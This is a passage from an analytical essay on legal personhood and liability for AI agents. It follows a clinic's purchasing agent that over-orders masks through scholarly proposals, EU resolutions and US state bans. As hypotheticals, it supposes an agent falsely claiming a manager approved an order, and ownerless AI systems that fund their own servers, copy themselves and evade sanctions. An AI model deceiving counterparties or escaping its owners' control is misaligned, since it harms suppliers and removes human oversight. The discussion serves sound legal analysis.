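Teubner also wants a machine's own misconduct to count as a breach of duty for which the company is liable. Suppose the agent had falsely told the supplier that the manager had approved the larger order. Under a rule that required human fault, the supplier would have to show that somebody at the clinic had been careless, and perhaps nobody had. Under Teubner's rule, the agent's false statement would be enough to make the clinic pay.

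Lawmakers could try to get this result without giving the agent any status. Many legal systems make owners pay when their dogs bite people, without treating the dogs as legal persons. However, a bite is easy to recognise as harmful, whereas a large order may be a sensible gamble. To decide whether the agent had done wrong, a court would have to ask what a competent buyer with the same information would have ordered. It would then be judging the agent's conduct much as it judges an employee's, even if it didn't call the agent a legal person. This makes Teubner's proposal more natural, but not necessary.

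The association fits a different version of the case, in which the manager and the agent settled the order over a week of messages, each changing what the other proposed. The court wouldn't need to find out whose idea the extra masks were. But an association gets its money from its members, so they need a rule for sharing losses. If the software company were a member and had agreed to carry a third of any loss, it would pay 6,000 euros and the clinic 12,000. If instead the agents of a hundred clinics had driven up one another's orders, and the clinics had paid equally into a risk pool, each clinic would lose 180 euros.

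Finally, the agent might be a full legal person that buys in its own name. If the clinic has given it 5,000 euros, the agent pays all of it toward the debt, and the supplier loses the other 13,000 euros.

| Status of the agent | Who owes the price | Who loses the 18,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Clinic | Clinic |
| Representative acting within its authority | Clinic | Clinic |
| Representative exceeding a limit the supplier knew about | Nobody, for the excess | Supplier, unless the agent's misconduct makes the clinic liable |
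| Part of an association | Association | Its members, for example 12,000 for the clinic and 6,000 for the software company |
| Part of a network with a risk pool | Pool | 100 clinics, at 180 each |
| Legal person with 5,000 euros | Agent | Clinic 5,000, supplier 13,000 |

### Partial legal subjects

German law already has statuses that fall short of full personhood. In *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects in Electronic Commerce*, Gruber (2014) points out that a child can inherit before it is born, and that an association of flat owners has partial legal capacity. Gruber adopts the jurist Eugen Ehrlich's idea that there is no single legal capacity, only many capacities that developed at different times.

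Gruber distinguishes a machine that is part of a legal subject from one that is itself a partial legal subject. A German case from 2009 illustrates the first kind. A man kept the password to his eBay account in a desk, and his wife used the account to advertise a "Cartier style" necklace. The Federal Court of Justice held him liable for the resulting infringement as if he had acted himself, because he hadn't kept the password safe. In Gruber's reading, the court treated the account as an extension of the man.

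Gruber doubts that the law can treat everything autonomous software does as its owner's act, because this becomes less reasonable the more independently the software acts. He would therefore let a software agent make binding declarations for someone else, as a human representative does. Critics object that only a legal subject can be a representative, and that software isn't one. Gruber replies that the law can make it a legal subject for this purpose alone.

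He also suggests that agents might own property, so that there is money to pay claims against them, or that the law might require insurance. A policy covering 18,000 euros would pay the mask supplier in full. But the clinic could buy the same policy for a tool, so the insurance would protect the supplier whether or not the agent was a legal subject.

None of this would give the agent basic rights. Gruber thinks a machine would have to be integrated into human society and resemble people in body as well as mind to have those. This seems too strict if a machine could suffer without looking like us, but it shows that a claim to dignity requires much more than the power to sign for a clinic.

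### The European Parliament's electronic persons

In February 2017, the European Parliament went further than Gruber. It asked the European Commission to consider eventually creating a legal status for robots, so that the most sophisticated could be "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. The Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous robots are, the less we can regard them as simple tools of their makers, owners or users. The resolution listed this status as only one of several solutions to explore, and it was not law.

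More than 150 specialists in AI, law and other fields signed an open letter against the idea in 2018. In an October 2020 resolution on civil liability, the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead puts duties on the companies and public bodies that supply or use AI systems.

Schirmer (2019), in *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, accepts that there are gaps in responsibility but rejects the Parliament's remedy. He warns of a "humanization trap". He argues that once something is a full legal person, anyone who wants to deny it a right that other persons have must justify the exclusion. We would have to explain why robots shouldn't enjoy worker protection or constitutional rights. With partial legal capacity, whoever wants to add a right must justify adding it. A German company awaiting registration, for example, can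 sign the contracts it needs to get started but lacks powers that depend on registration.

The history of companies gives this warning some support. American companies began with powers to trade and sue, and have since gained most of people's constitutional rights, though not the right against self-incrimination. Still, they can't vote, and courts have had little trouble explaining why. The trap seems to come from political pressure as much as logic, and granting only partial legal capacity might not avoid it either.

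Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known case against electronic persons in 2017. They agree that legal personhood is a useful fiction and that lawmakers can divide it into parts, but they object that having legal duties doesn't ensure that anyone can enforce them. A legal person may have no money, or may have plenty but be beyond the reach of the courts. People could then use a robot as a liability shield, keeping the profits from its work and leaving it liable for the losses.

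The mask supplier's missing 13,000 euros shows how this would work, and the International Tin Council is a precedent. A group of states had set up the Council to steady the price of tin, and in 1985 it ran out of money, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. The House of Lords held in 1989 that its creditors couldn't recover the debts from the member states, because the Council was a separate legal person.

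Defenders of electronic persons can reply that company law already allows this. The clinic could set up a subsidiary with 5,000 euros, have it own the purchasing agent, and leave the supplier in the same position. That is true, but it is hardly a reason to create a second way to limit liability. Suppliers also know how to protect themselves when they deal with a subsidiary. They can ask for payment in advance or a guarantee from the parent company, and a court can sometimes hold owners liable if they have abused the company. New kinds of legal person would need similar safeguards from the start. *Beyond Personhood* (2025) reports the same division among scholars, some of whom think limited standing would help to assign liability while others fear it would protect the people behind the machine.

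### Personhood for a purpose

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society confers to solve particular problems. A society can confer these separately, so it could make an AI system answerable to sanctions without giving it a vote. They think it is a mistake to ask what an AI system really is before deciding its status.

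Their main precedent is maritime law. A ship can do great harm while its owner is abroad or hidden behind several companies, so a claimant can sue the ship instead, and a court can arrest it and sell it to pay the debt. Nobody has to believe that the ship is conscious. New Zealand, by contrast, made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 to protect it, because the local Māori people regard the river as an ancestor to whom they owe care.

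Leibo and colleagues are most concerned about AI systems that have no identifiable owner. They imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner's death, and then harms someone. A rule that owners must pay would leave the victim with nobody to sue. Even a living owner might avoid liability by arguing that he neither controlled nor foresaw what the system did.

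For systems with owners, they suggest a "digital peculium". In Roman law, the peculium was a fund that a slave owner let a slave use in business, and the owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. An AI agent might similarly need registered capital or insurance before it could trade. Because a peculium limits the owner's liability, its fairness depends on the size of the fund. A legal minimum of 18,000 euros would protect the mask supplier, but a minimum of 5,000, with a cap on the clinic's liability, would leave the supplier in the same position as the electronic person did.

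If a system had no owner, courts would act against it directly. They could seize its funds, cut off its access to computing power or revoke the registration that allowed it to do business. But an AI agent, unlike a ship, can copy itself and return under another name. Leibo and colleagues suggest recording each agent's ancestry so that a copy inherits its parent's reputation. They also describe a system in which agents could operate only under supervisors, who would face sanctions if they failed to keep watch.

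An agent's own knowledge could make such sanctions more effective. A court that seized the agent's store would take two years of records that the clinic couldn't easily replace, much as it takes something valuable when it arrests a ship. The sanction would work only if nobody had kept a backup.

Personhood may also add little when an agent has no owner. Governments could require every agent to have a registered owner and tell computing companies to refuse service to the rest. An agent that could evade this rule could probably evade registration as a person too. Leibo and colleagues have a better argument about agents that become useful to many people before their owners disappear. If hundreds of firms relied on such an agent to settle disputes, switching it off might do more damage than giving it a limited status and a guardian.

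The pragmatic view also faces the objection from wrongful exclusion, since the Romans found it useful to let enslaved people trade while denying them freedom. Leibo and colleagues can reply that societies have since learned from painful experience to insist on human dignity, but enslaved people had a claim to freedom before then. So although pragmatism seems useful for deciding who should pay for masks, it seems a poor guide to whether someone may be owned.

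### A fourth power in society

*The Digital Gorilla* is about how power is distributed, not who pays for a particular loss. It proposes seeing some AI systems as a fourth kind of societal actor, alongside the people, the state and enterprises. The label doesn't make them legal persons. It applies when others have to organise their behaviour around a system, treat its outputs as decisions and can't easily avoid it.

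By this standard, the clinic's purchasing agent probably does not qualify, because a supplier who dislikes its decision can telephone the manager. If most hospitals in a country bought through one system, suppliers would have no such way around it, and the system would qualify. A system that had learned nothing from its own dealings might also qualify. In 2020, the British government used an algorithm to assign grades to students whose exams it had cancelled because of the pandemic. *The Digital Gorilla* includes this among its examples of authority delegated to AI, but the algorithm only applied a formula to past results. The criterion measures how much power a system has, and the system's own knowledge matters only where it adds to that power.

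The proposal divides power into five forms:

- economic power over money, work and resources;
- power over data and what people accept as fact;
- power over the stories that people tell about those facts;
- authority that people accept as legitimate;
- physical force and control over movement.

We can then ask who gains or loses each form of power when AI enters an institution, and who can push back. For example, a government might use AI to watch its citizens during an emergency and keep the system afterwards. *The Digital Gorilla* recommends that such systems expire automatically unless lawmakers renew them, and that independent boards be able to stop them sooner. For workplaces where software sets pay and working hours, the paper suggests giving workers access to data about their own performance and letting unions bargain over the software. These proposals follow James Madison's constitutional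 design, in which separate powers check one another.

These are sensible measures, but most of them would make as much sense if AI were only a tool of governments and employers. The comparison with Madison is also strained. Congress can check a president because the president doesn't own it, whereas companies own most AI systems and can change or withdraw them. Treating AI as a separate power might draw attention away from the owners.

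The best reply is that owners can lose practical control of what they own. Once an organisation has rebuilt its procedures around a system and its staff have forgotten how to manage without it, it may be unable to switch the system off without more disruption than it would accept. The government could still abandon the grading algorithm, and after public protests it used teachers' assessments instead. Whether AI is becoming a fourth power therefore depends partly on how often institutions can still abandon the systems they use. *The Digital Gorilla* leaves open who should be liable when an AI system causes harm, so it is compatible with almost any answer to the case of the masks.

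### Laws against AI persons

Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI before anyone has granted it. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House approved a bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026. As of 29 June 2026, bills were also pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri, and the Nonhuman Rights Project was challenging Utah's law in court.

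Some of these measures cover much more than AI. Washington's bill puts AI in a list with weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects, and its sponsor introduced it after voters in the city of Everett gave legal rights to a river. Ohio's House Bill 469 is more specific. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), it would prevent AI systems from marrying, owning property, holding a leadership position in a business or bearing liability.

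SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer. The comparison works for rights but not for legal powers, because an electronic agent, unlike a hammer, can commit the business that uses it to pay 20,000 euros, in Oklahoma as elsewhere. A ban on personhood needn't change this, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act treats the agent as a tool. But the bans would make it hard for states to adopt Teubner's limited personhood or to let a court treat an ownerless agent as a defendant.

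Some bills also declare that AI systems are not sentient, and Missouri's would do so for all purposes under state law. Critics of the Ohio bill, writing in News From The States, object that it rules on a metaphysical question. The Regulatory Review's article makes a similar complaint, though it accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. It cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within ten years.

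This is a good objection to legislating about sentience, but a weaker one to a ban on personhood. Companies are legal persons though they feel nothing, so lawmakers could deny AI systems that status without taking a view on what they feel. And if an AI system could suffer, the law could protect it from cruelty, as it does animals, without letting it own property. Legislators have put both questions in one bill, which makes the dispute about liability depend on the one about AI minds.

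In October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. Timaite and Castelle have a similar worry about "agency washing". The Pope also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight.

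Supporters of a limited status can answer that it needn't give companies an excuse. Under Teubner's scheme, the clinic pays for its agent's misconduct even when no employee was at fault, so it is less likely to escape liability than under a law that requires human carelessness. Treating the agent as a tool can also obscure responsibility by leaving a gap in which no one is liable. But this answer applies only to compensation. If an AI system refused someone bail, later compensation from a fund wouldn't replace a judge who had to examine the case and give reasons. The Pope's warning is therefore more persuasive about prisons and weapons than about masks.

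The bans have a similar limit. Ohio's bill would make users liable for harm that AI systems cause, which is clear as long as there is a user. It would not help the victim of a system whose owner had died and which nobody else was using. The Regulatory Review's article suggests that legislators could let their bans expire after ten years unless renewed, or require a review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had changed. Another reason for review would arise if ownerless systems appeared in significant numbers, because a ban could then do harm even if nobody ever showed that a machine was conscious.
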